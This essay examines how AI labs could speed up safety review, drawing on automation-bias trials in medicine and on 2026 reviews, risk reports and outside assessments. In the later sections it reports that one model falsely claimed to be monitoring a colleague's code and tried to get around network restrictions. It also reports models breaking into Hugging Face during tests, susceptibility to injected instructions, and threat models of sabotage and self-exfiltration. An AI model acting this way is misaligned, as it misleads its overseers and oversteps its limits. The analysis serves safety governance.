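Speeding up the AI's share of the work fivefold cuts the review by more than half, to about 13 days. Doubling that speed saves less than two more days, and no further speedup can bring the total below the 9.3 days of human work. By that stage, the lab would gain more from a second expert, who would save 4.7 days if the two people could split the human work evenly.

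Even so, a 13-day review would greatly shorten the wait. With a release every 31 days, the team's utilisation would fall from 90% to 42%. At high variability, the average wait before a review starts would fall from 261 days to about 10. But the company could easily use up this spare time by releasing models more often. A release every two weeks would raise utilisation to 93%, slightly above the original 90%. With a release every 12 days, a gap that occurred once between Claude releases in spring 2026, the work would again exceed the team's capacity.

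The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't change the amount of human work. An audit that runs thousands of conversations will produce more alarms to check and more surprising results to explain. If this increases the human work by half, the review takes almost 18 days instead of 13. But people can do some of their work while the tests are running, which shortens the review.

### The work that is left for people

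Some of the human work in a safety review can't be reduced much, because some tests measure how a model affects what people can do. Anthropic ran two trials of Mythos 5.2, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth metals. Each had 16 participants. According to results quoted by Mowshowitz, 13 in the first trial and 14 in the second said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. If every participant used the full 16 hours, the two trials took 512 hours of work before grading. Replacing the participants with an AI system wouldn't show how much the model helps a real person.

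Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a campaign to manipulate public opinion, using simulated people as the targets. The score was in the range that the company associates with a higher level of danger. The simulation was quicker than a human trial, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because nobody knew whether real people would have reacted the same way.

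Judging which findings matter is also still hard to automate. The biology trial suggested that Mythos 5.2 was very good at searching the literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which technical details were important. A model with that weakness can list many possible dangers but rank the serious one far too low.

When AI speeds up only the first step of a review, the people who check its findings run short of time. Anthropic's product Claude Security, for example, scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs, which people then review. Suppose a team can check 20 reported flaws a week. If AI raises the number of reports from 10 a week to 100, the team can check only twice as many as before and falls behind by 80 reports every week.

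A lab could keep such a backlog down by setting conditions that an AI system's findings must meet before they reach its experts. The AI could first repeat the test several times, mark the relevant lines of the transcript and combine the finding with others about the same problem. This takes computing time but saves the experts' time.

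## Do human reviewers become less careful when AI helps them?

AI saves review time by doing some of the work people would otherwise do, but they still have to catch its mistakes and often miss them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, but much of the best evidence now comes from medicine, where a biopsy or a later diagnosis can show whether the doctor's judgment and the AI's output were correct.

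Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer may accept something the AI got wrong, such as a false claim in a draft report. A reviewer may also miss a problem because the AI missed it, for example by never opening a dangerous transcript that an AI grader scored as harmless.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) gives the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis.

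| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary work. The AI was simulated, it made far more mistakes than a real screening system, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

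People also follow bad advice from each other. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy about as much when the researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to AI. A lab therefore can't solve the problem just by having a colleague write the first draft instead of an AI.

An AI's failure to flag a problem can do as much harm as a false alarm. Adnan Taib and colleagues asked ten British breast-screening readers to examine 60 mammograms with and without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that, working alone, the readers found 71% of the cancers the AI had missed, but only 39% when they had its help. When the AI flagged harmless tissue, the readers did better with its help, correctly clearing 39% of the cases compared with 21% without it.

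Readers can recheck a place that the AI wrongly flags, but when the AI misses something, no flag prompts them to look again. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, and the readers had little experience working with AI, so the size of the drop may not apply elsewhere. The difference between false alarms and misses still matters for safety review, because AI graders pass the great majority of transcripts and people mainly read the flagged ones.

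### Judging before or after the AI

Having people reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's may do little to stop them from following its mistakes. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues tested this with six radiologists and 200 mammograms. They shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling the radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it first. When they had already given their own answer, they changed it towards the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (34%).

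Judging first therefore made almost no difference, though the two figures measure slightly different things. A radiologist who saw the wrong rating first and agreed with it might have made the same mistake alone, but someone who drops a correct answer after seeing the AI's has clearly done so because of the AI.

Writing down a first answer is still useful because it shows when the AI changed a reviewer's mind. Without that record, a lab can't tell whether the reviewer agreed with the AI or just deferred to it. Pesapane's team suggests that radiologists document their first impression for similar reasons.

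Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI's rating cut both error rates to about 17 or 18%. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the heatmap session seems to have come last, when the radiologists had already seen the images twice. Sánchez is more sceptical about explanations in general, because a persuasive one can increase trust without helping people tell good advice from bad. A heatmap at least directs the reader back to the image. The equivalent in safety review is a link to the exact lines of a transcript, which a reviewer can check much more easily than a fluent paragraph explaining why the transcript is harmless.

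### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence that AI help can work comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read each low-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one.

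Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support reduced readings by 44%, to about 1.1 per woman instead of two. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results, which also include interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one.

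| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), AI support reduced interval cancers by 12%. But the difference was 82 cases against 93, which could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial narrowly passed its main test. It shows that a large cut in mammogram reading didn't let many more cancers through.

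It is less clear how much the extra detections helped. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Later screening would probably have found some of the others, and some might never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure such overdiagnosis, or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial also covered only one round of screening, with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. In *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026), the radiologist Amy Patel questions whether the results apply in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. A Korean study in a single-reader programme gives some reassurance, though it wasn't randomised. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, radiologists there found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI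 support and 5.01 without.

MASAI measured only the combined results of the radiologists and the AI, so it can't show whether the radiologists became less careful. Their own reading could have got worse even as screening improved overall. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and Jessie Gommers, the first author, says the results don't support replacing radiologists with AI.

Other trials have used AI to replace one of the two readers, with less consistent results. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that detection stayed about the same on average. But the number of women called back for more tests ranged from slightly lower to 90% higher, depending largely on what happened when the AI and the radiologist disagreed. When clinics used AI to sort mammograms by risk, detection also stayed about the same and recalls fell by 11%.

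Human reviewers can also judge disagreements badly. A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found slightly more cancers. But AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the radiologists tended to agree with the AI too often when it had wrongly flagged a mammogram, and too rarely when it was right.

### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

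Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied how well endoscopists at four Polish centres worked without AI after they had become used to it. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen.

According to Zhou's (2025) summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

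A drop of six percentage points within three months would be alarming if the AI had caused it, but other things may have changed between the two periods the study compared. Zhou notes that the researchers didn't report how long the endoscopists spent looking, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find. It's also unclear how patients ended up in the group without AI. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed the same.

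The result is more convincing because the later group of patients included more men. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so the detection rate should have gone up.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian figures count polyps of at least five millimetres, so the table's rows for the two countries aren't directly comparable.

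| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI. Some of that gain seems to last, but that lasting part disappears after accounting for which endoscopists did the colonoscopies, because several with low detection rates did very few in the last phase. For the experienced group, the data make a fall in detection as large as the Polish one unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one.

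The Norwegian trial may have missed some loss of skill, because it left out the smallest polyps. The AI also hadn't helped the experienced endoscopists, so they may never have depended on it. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to judge them individually.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, which followed endoscopists at one centre for three years. Their detection rate without AI didn't fall, and the endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study team included developers of the AI system, so the results warrant some caution.

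A lasting loss of skill therefore looks unproven, at least in colonoscopy. Budzyń's team calls its study "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue in one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), that people naturally practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and pay more attention to other tasks. They think this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails.

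### Reviewing papers and written cases

Lab reviewers mostly read text, and the largest trial with written material comes from an AI research conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly selected half of nearly 45,000 peer reviews for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) to receive AI feedback. The AI could post private comments on a review about an hour after it was submitted. These included requests for detail where a criticism was vague, pointers to passages in the paper that answered the reviewer's questions, and objections to unprofessional remarks. The feedback took about a minute to produce and cost around 50 cents per review.

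Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. But most reviewers changed nothing, so the average effect was small. Reviews selected for feedback grew by an average of only 14 words more than the others.

Reviewers had little opportunity to defer to the ICLR system because they had already judged the paper and the AI offered no verdict to copy. But it also didn't suggest new criticisms, so it wasn't designed to catch serious flaws that reviewers had overlooked.

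The trial also can't show whether the reviews became more accurate, because there is no definitive measure of a paper's quality to check them against. Thakkar and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at another conference in which two committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers.

People find it harder to use AI well when it offers a complete conclusion. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written medical cases, and some of the doctors had help from GPT-4. Those with help had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The doctors using GPT-4 may have asked it poor questions or rejected good answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test these explanations.

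Training doesn't seem to be enough to prevent mistakes. In another trial, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who received advice with serious errors planted by the researchers still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can easily check its output. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. None of these trials tested that idea directly, but it would explain why doctors gained so little from a model that did much better than they did.

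### Why a lab can't count on the Swedish results

In the Swedish MASAI trial, a radiologist looked at every mammogram, but reviewers at a lab can read only a small share of the transcripts. The trial therefore supports using AI to decide whether a case gets one human reading or two, but it doesn't support ignoring every transcript that an AI grader scores as harmless.

The Swedish researchers could also count missed cancers, because many come to light within two years. An AI lab gets some feedback quickly, as OpenAI did when users complained about the GPT-4o update, but it may never find out that a grader overlooked a subtle deception.

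Without such feedback, a bad system can stay in use for a long time. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Sánchez cites a later check of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't judge the overall error rate. Safety reviewers who each read a few transcripts have the same problem.

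Conclusions drafted by AI are especially risky. Suppose an AI system drafts a finding that a new model falls short of a biological weapons threshold. To check it properly, the person who signs off has to weigh the trials, the experts' disagreements and the gaps in the evidence, which is most of the work of writing it. A reviewer who reads the draft quickly might miss a weak argument even if they notice a wrong number.

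Review would be safer if people wrote the conclusion first and then had AI look for omissions and errors, as Anthropic did with its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1. This order alone may not stop people from accepting bad suggestions, as the mammography experiment showed. But a list of possible omissions gives reviewers specific points to check and leaves the overall judgement to them.

The results also depend on how reviewers use the time AI saves. In the Swedish trial, high-risk mammograms still got two readers. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a Spanish radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), expects AI to free up time for complex cases.

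AI may free up less of radiologists' time than the 44% reduction suggests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that even halving the reading would have only a low to moderate effect on the total workload of radiologists at Norway's breast centres. Each reading takes just 30 to 60 seconds, and radiologists have many other tasks. A lab could similarly overestimate the time saved if it assumed that its experts' total workload fell in proportion to the share of transcripts that AI reads.

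If a lab uses the time AI saves to launch earlier, the difficult cases get no extra attention. Its reviewers may also check the AI's work less thoroughly, as patent examiners searched less when they had fewer hours per application.

### How a lab could check its reviewers

The simplest check is for people to read a random sample of the transcripts that the AI passed, without seeing its scores. If they read 300 and find no serious problem, the lab can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed transcripts contain one. At ten minutes each, this takes 50 hours.

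However, 1% of 100,000 transcripts is still 1,000. A sample of 300 can show that a grader doesn't miss problems often, but the sample will probably not include rare ones. To find those, reviewers could also read transcripts that scored just below the alarm level and some from the most dangerous scenarios. The lab should report those results separately, because they don't show how common problems are in the whole set.

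A lab can plant errors to test its human reviewers as well as the AI. Someone outside the review team could add transcripts with known problems to the pile the AI marked as harmless, put a few false statements into a draft report, and count how many the reviewers catch. The lab needs both tests, because someone who is good at rejecting false claims may still overlook what the AI missed. If the lab also gave some of the planted errors to reviewers working without AI, it could measure directly whether AI makes reviewers less careful.

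The planted errors should be rare and realistic. Reviewers who expect an error in every third transcript will read more carefully than usual, so the lab will learn little about how carefully they normally read. But with few planted errors, the results from one release are imprecise. If reviewers catch 18 out of 20, their true success rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%, so a lab would have to combine results from several releases. Whoever plants the errors must also keep a list of them and remove them all before the sign-off.

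A lab should also record how often people overrule the AI. Sánchez proposes this as a possible safety measure for hospitals but says researchers still need to test whether it works. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI is wrong. Reviewers who overrule 1% of an AI grader's scores may be catching every mistake if the grader is wrong 1% of the time, but they are accepting at least seven eighths of its mistakes if it is wrong 8% of the time. The random sample helps estimate that error rate, provided the lab also rereads some of the transcripts that the AI flagged.

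Reviewers could write down their own score before they see the AI's. The lab could then count how often they changed their scores and ask another person, who doesn't know which score came from the AI, whether each change was an improvement. This is too slow for thousands of transcripts, but a lab could do it for the few dozen that matter most to the decision.

Graders need regular tests too. In an editorial on the British eye-tracking study, Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists may overlook changes in an AI system's performance after a software update. She recommends regularly testing the system on a separate set of local cases. A lab could likewise test each new grader on the same set of transcripts, which several experts have already scored. It would have to keep the set out of the models' training data and add examples of new kinds of misbehaviour as they appear.

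Reviewers could also score new transcripts without AI from time to time, like the "AI-off practice" that van de Sande and colleagues recommend for endoscopists. This would keep up their skills and show whether they were getting worse. The lab should compare their scores with those of several experts who also worked without AI. If it used the AI's scores as the standard, reviewers who had learned to copy the AI's mistakes would look better than those who caught them.

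## Can safety review be separated from the release date?

A company can reduce the review work it has to do in the weeks before a launch. It can do less review for a model that resembles one it has already tested, assess its models' shared risks every few months, and test models before its own staff use them. Anthropic uses all three methods to some extent, and its published documents show where they save time and where they go wrong.

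### Borrowing an earlier model's results

The depth of a tiered review depends on how much a model differs from one already reviewed. Anthropic reviewed Claude Opus 4.8 this way in May 2026. It had already run its full set of evaluations on a stronger model, Mythos Preview, and concluded that the model fell short of the thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. If Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview, it should fall short of those thresholds too.

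Anthropic ran automated biology tests on Opus 4.8 but no expert red-teaming, uplift trials or staff survey. For chemical weapons, it relied mostly on what experts had found when they tested Mythos Preview. It also calculated Opus 4.8's score on its capability index from 11 tests instead of the 25 it had used for earlier launches. The score was 155.5, between those of Opus 4.7 (154.1) and Mythos Preview (158.3).

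Giving some models a lighter review can save a lot of time. Suppose the invented team needs 28 days for a full review but only 10 for a light one, and two out of every three models qualify for the light one. The average review then takes 16 days. With a release every 31 days, utilisation falls from 90% to 52%, and the average wait at high variability falls from 261 days to about 17.

The argument depends on the comparison being sound, but Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview on two of the biology tests. One measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past the safety screening at companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic thinks the grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach Mythos Preview took, and the company doesn't use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

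Opus 4.8 was also slightly better at predicting how well RNA sequences would work. Anthropic responded by adding a measure that covers only the most promising sequences, because those are the ones a designer would make. On that measure, Opus 4.8 did much worse than Mythos Preview.

Both explanations are plausible, and Opus 4.8 also did worse on seven of nine general life-science tests. But Anthropic devised the new measure after the old one gave an awkward result. A company that looks for flaws mainly in the tests that contradict its conclusion will usually find some. It would be safer to decide beforehand that if a model beats the reference on a test of a dangerous ability, experts will examine that ability directly.

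### What a model can't inherit

A weaker model can still behave worse than a stronger one, so evidence about behaviour doesn't carry over in the same way. Opus 4.8 was more capable than Opus 4.7 but somewhat easier to mislead with malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, at least before Anthropic applied its safeguards. During training it also reasoned more often about how its answers would be graded. Anthropic found these problems because it gave Opus 4.8 a new alignment assessment, including its own behavioural audit and outside testing.

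Wider access can create new risks even if the model is no more capable. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but anyone could use Opus 4.8. The company therefore added two dangers to the earlier analysis: the model might undermine research at other AI companies, or it might distort decisions inside governments.

The conclusion about automated research was the hardest to transfer. Anthropic had cleared Mythos Preview partly because it saw no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of its own progress. It wrote that this conclusion would "carry over directly" to Opus 4.8. But the pace of Anthropic's research isn't a property of Opus 4.8, and it could have changed between April and May even if the company had released nothing.

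### When small steps add up

Opus 4.8 scored 1.4 points higher than Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's index. Three gains of that size would close the gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release to the public. If a company compares each new model only with the one before, each gain can look too small to justify a full review.

Anthropic has so far avoided this mistake with its flagship models. It compared Opus 4.8 with a fully tested model and, in July, Opus 5 with Fable 5, which it had also tested in depth. It used a similar argument for the smaller Sonnet 5 in June. The Opus 5 comparison was close, though, because Opus 5 scored slightly above Mythos 5 on the company's index.

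Anthropic's written policy leaves more room for drift than its practice does. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". An analysis in a system card counts as public analysis, so a lightly reviewed model can raise the capability level that the next model must significantly exceed before a separate analysis is required.

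Anthropic's older rule was stricter on this point. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company compared a new model with the last one it had comprehensively assessed. It had to do another comprehensive assessment if automated tests suggested a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

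The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. Companies that sign it can skip some work, including independent outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. They must compare the two models separately for each kind of risk. The new model must not score higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the company must not know of any other difference that would increase the risk.

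Under the code, the reference model must have completed the full process, unless it was on the market before the code came out. This prevents companies from using one lightly reviewed model as the reference for the next. If the reference model later no longer qualifies, the company has to find another or do the work it skipped. On a strict reading of the code, Opus 4.8's two better biology results might have ruled out a light review of its biological risks.

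A good rule for labs would combine these ideas. Labs would always compare a new model with the last fully reviewed one, the reference model. They would do a full review if the new model exceeded the reference model's score on any test of a dangerous ability by a margin set in advance, or if six months had passed since the last full review. If access broadens, the tools become more powerful or an incident involves the reference model, labs should reopen the affected part of the assessment. They should also occasionally give a full review to a model that qualifies for a light one, to find out what the light reviews miss.

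### Reports on a regular schedule

Other risks depend more on the company than on any one model. They depend, for example, on how well the company protects its models from theft, whether it notices when they misbehave in internal use, and how much they speed up its research. Reassessing these risks for every launch would waste reviewers' time.

Anthropic covers these subjects in its risk reports. Version 3.4 of its policy, which was still in force in early December, requires a report every three to six months. Each report must describe the company's models and safeguards as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must cover all the models in public use, and internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. At Anthropic's recent pace of about one flagship release every 38 days, each report covers between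 two and five new releases.

However, a report may be a month out of date when it appears, and the next one can be six months away. If Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has to publish an analysis within 30 days, so readers don't always have to wait for the next report.

The policy requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review. Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report. Anthropic says it wants to move towards finishing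 outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report.

### What the August 2026 report revealed

Anthropic published its most recent risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report disclosed a powerful internal model that the company doesn't plan to release. It also disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026.

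Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during those eleven months. A launch review can show that a filter works without revealing that part of the company isn't using it. A report on the whole company is more likely to reveal such a gap, though this one still lasted almost a year. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much voluntarily.

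The report also raised the company's estimate of the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The table shows how this alignment risk rating changed.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 system card | Very low |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 system card | Very low, after a correction |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 system card | Very low |
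| 24 July | Opus 5 system card | Based on Fable 5's "very low" rating |
| 14 August | Risk report | Low |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 system card | Low |

The summary of the Mythos 5 card originally gave the risk as "low". On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) changed it to "very low" to match the detailed section, which shows how easily risk labels get confused.

The later change was a real reassessment. Anthropic explained in the system card for Mythos 5.1 that it had become less certain because of recently disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. No new model triggered the change. A company that reconsidered its risks only before a launch might have taken longer to respond to those incidents.

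It also shows a weakness of inherited assessments. Opus 5 had been on sale for three weeks when Anthropic raised the rating for the models it had been compared with. Since Opus 5's rating depended on theirs, it should have risen too. A lab that reuses conclusions needs a list of which models rely on each assessment, so that it can update their ratings together.

### METR's objection

The August report also estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company's policy sets the warning threshold at double the normal pace, or two years' worth of progress in one year, as long as AI could plausibly account for much of the speedup. If computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year, the threshold would be training that becomes 81 times as effective in a year.

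In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also said it was less confident of this than before, as SiliconANGLE reported. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found a figure above two plausible.

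METR, which had access to the private version and other confidential data, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

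The difference between 1.97 and 2 doesn't matter in practice, and Anthropic had reason to think the real figure was lower. The problem was that readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to 2. They would reasonably have prepared differently if they had known that the company might already have crossed its own warning line.

In a second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR looked at more recent evidence. According to Brinsa, most of the staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers speed up. METR could tell readers about the removal and describe the missing evidence in general terms, but readers couldn't check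 the reasoning for themselves.

On 9 November, four days after METR published both documents, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. This is a strong argument for periodic reports, since no review of a single model would have shown whether the company's overall progress met the threshold.

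METR needed time for its review, which appeared 83 days after the August report. By then, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. By contrast, METR had only ten working days with Mythos 5.1 before that model launched. Reviewers who aren't tied to a launch can investigate more thoroughly, but their conclusions may be about models that the company has already replaced.

Outside reviews of these reports also vary a lot in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review for METR "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. A lab that wants credit for an outside review should say what the reviewers saw as well as what they concluded.

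### Testing before staff use a model

Light reviews and periodic reports both reduce the work before a launch. The argument for testing earlier is that a launch review comes too late to prevent some dangers.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) contrasts AI with ordinary products. A crash test protects the people who buy a car, and an unsold car is no danger to them. But someone could steal an AI model before its release, or employees could misuse it in secret. A model could also pursue its own goals while the company uses it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

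Theft is especially hard to undo. A company can withdraw a model from the public or tell its staff to stop using it, but someone can still steal the model as long as the company keeps a copy. METR therefore wanted companies to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and to hold off on training if they couldn't handle the result. At a minimum, it wanted them to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. METR still thought testing before release was necessary, because it helps prevent misuse by customers.

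Marius Hobbhahn goes further, arguing that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. In a post quoted by Axios, he wrote that external deployment is "just no longer the important barrier for harm". If he is right, testing a model before staff use it is also too late, because the tests can be dangerous.

An incident in July 2026 supports part of his argument. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their safety, and Axios reported that they did so autonomously. The breach shows that a safety test can hurt an outside organisation months before anyone decides on a release. One breach can't show how often this will happen, and it doesn't prove that the models had harmful goals of their own.

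A lab needs to check how well it can contain the model before running such tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring would all help. But he doesn't think they solve the underlying problem, that it's hard for people to securely contain something much smarter than they are.

Labs have started to separate safety review from the release date. Anthropic did a short alignment review of an early version of Mythos Preview before most of its staff could use it, and the August risk report has a section on Anthropic's review process for internal use. In November, Anthropic added an experimental 14-day wait before using new frontier models for research on AI capabilities. METR has also examined the risk from AI agents that companies use internally, without waiting for a launch. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*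 describes a one-month pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Anthropic's policy still doesn't quite do what METR asked for. It gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis of a risky internal model, counted from when the company decides the model is risky. By then, staff may have been using it for weeks.

A review that finishes before staff start using the model also misses some of the best evidence, which comes from their ordinary use. Anthropic drew its examples of Opus 4.8's weaknesses from a sample of about 5,600 sessions with the final model. In one, the model repeatedly claimed to be watching for errors in a colleague's code when nothing was running. Staff use also revealed rare attempts by the model to get around network restrictions.

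A lab could avoid this by widening access in steps. A small group would use the model first, with close monitoring and no access to the most sensitive systems, and reviewers would examine the results before more staff got access. This wouldn't reduce the total work, but it would spread the work over a longer period and let reviewers do some of it before exposure is greatest.

### Can a review stop anything without a launch to block?

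A launch date gives reviewers leverage because the company wants to release a model on a particular day, and an unanswered question can stop it, as happened when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Reviewers don't have this leverage over a periodic report, because the company can publish it despite their objections and keep selling the same models.

The record so far gives this objection some support. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 18 days after it raised its alignment risk rating. That may have been the right decision, since it still considered the risk low, but nothing suggests that the higher rating delayed the model. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A revision would improve the report, but Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7 and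 given Mythos Preview to its partners.

A company can also act between launches. On 30 November, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause applied to future models as a group, which a review of one model could not have done. It came less than a month after METR's findings and Anthropic's announcement about the threshold. These may have influenced the decision, but the policy did not require it. The chief executive announced the pause and can presumably end it.

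The objection is right about reports that carry no consequences, but a review can block more than a public release. Reviewers could also delay the start of a large training run, a model's first use by most of the staff, or its access to the company's own code and computers. These steps come earlier, and blocking one can prevent harm that cancelling a launch can't. They are also less visible, so outsiders would be less likely to notice if the company ignored its reviewers.

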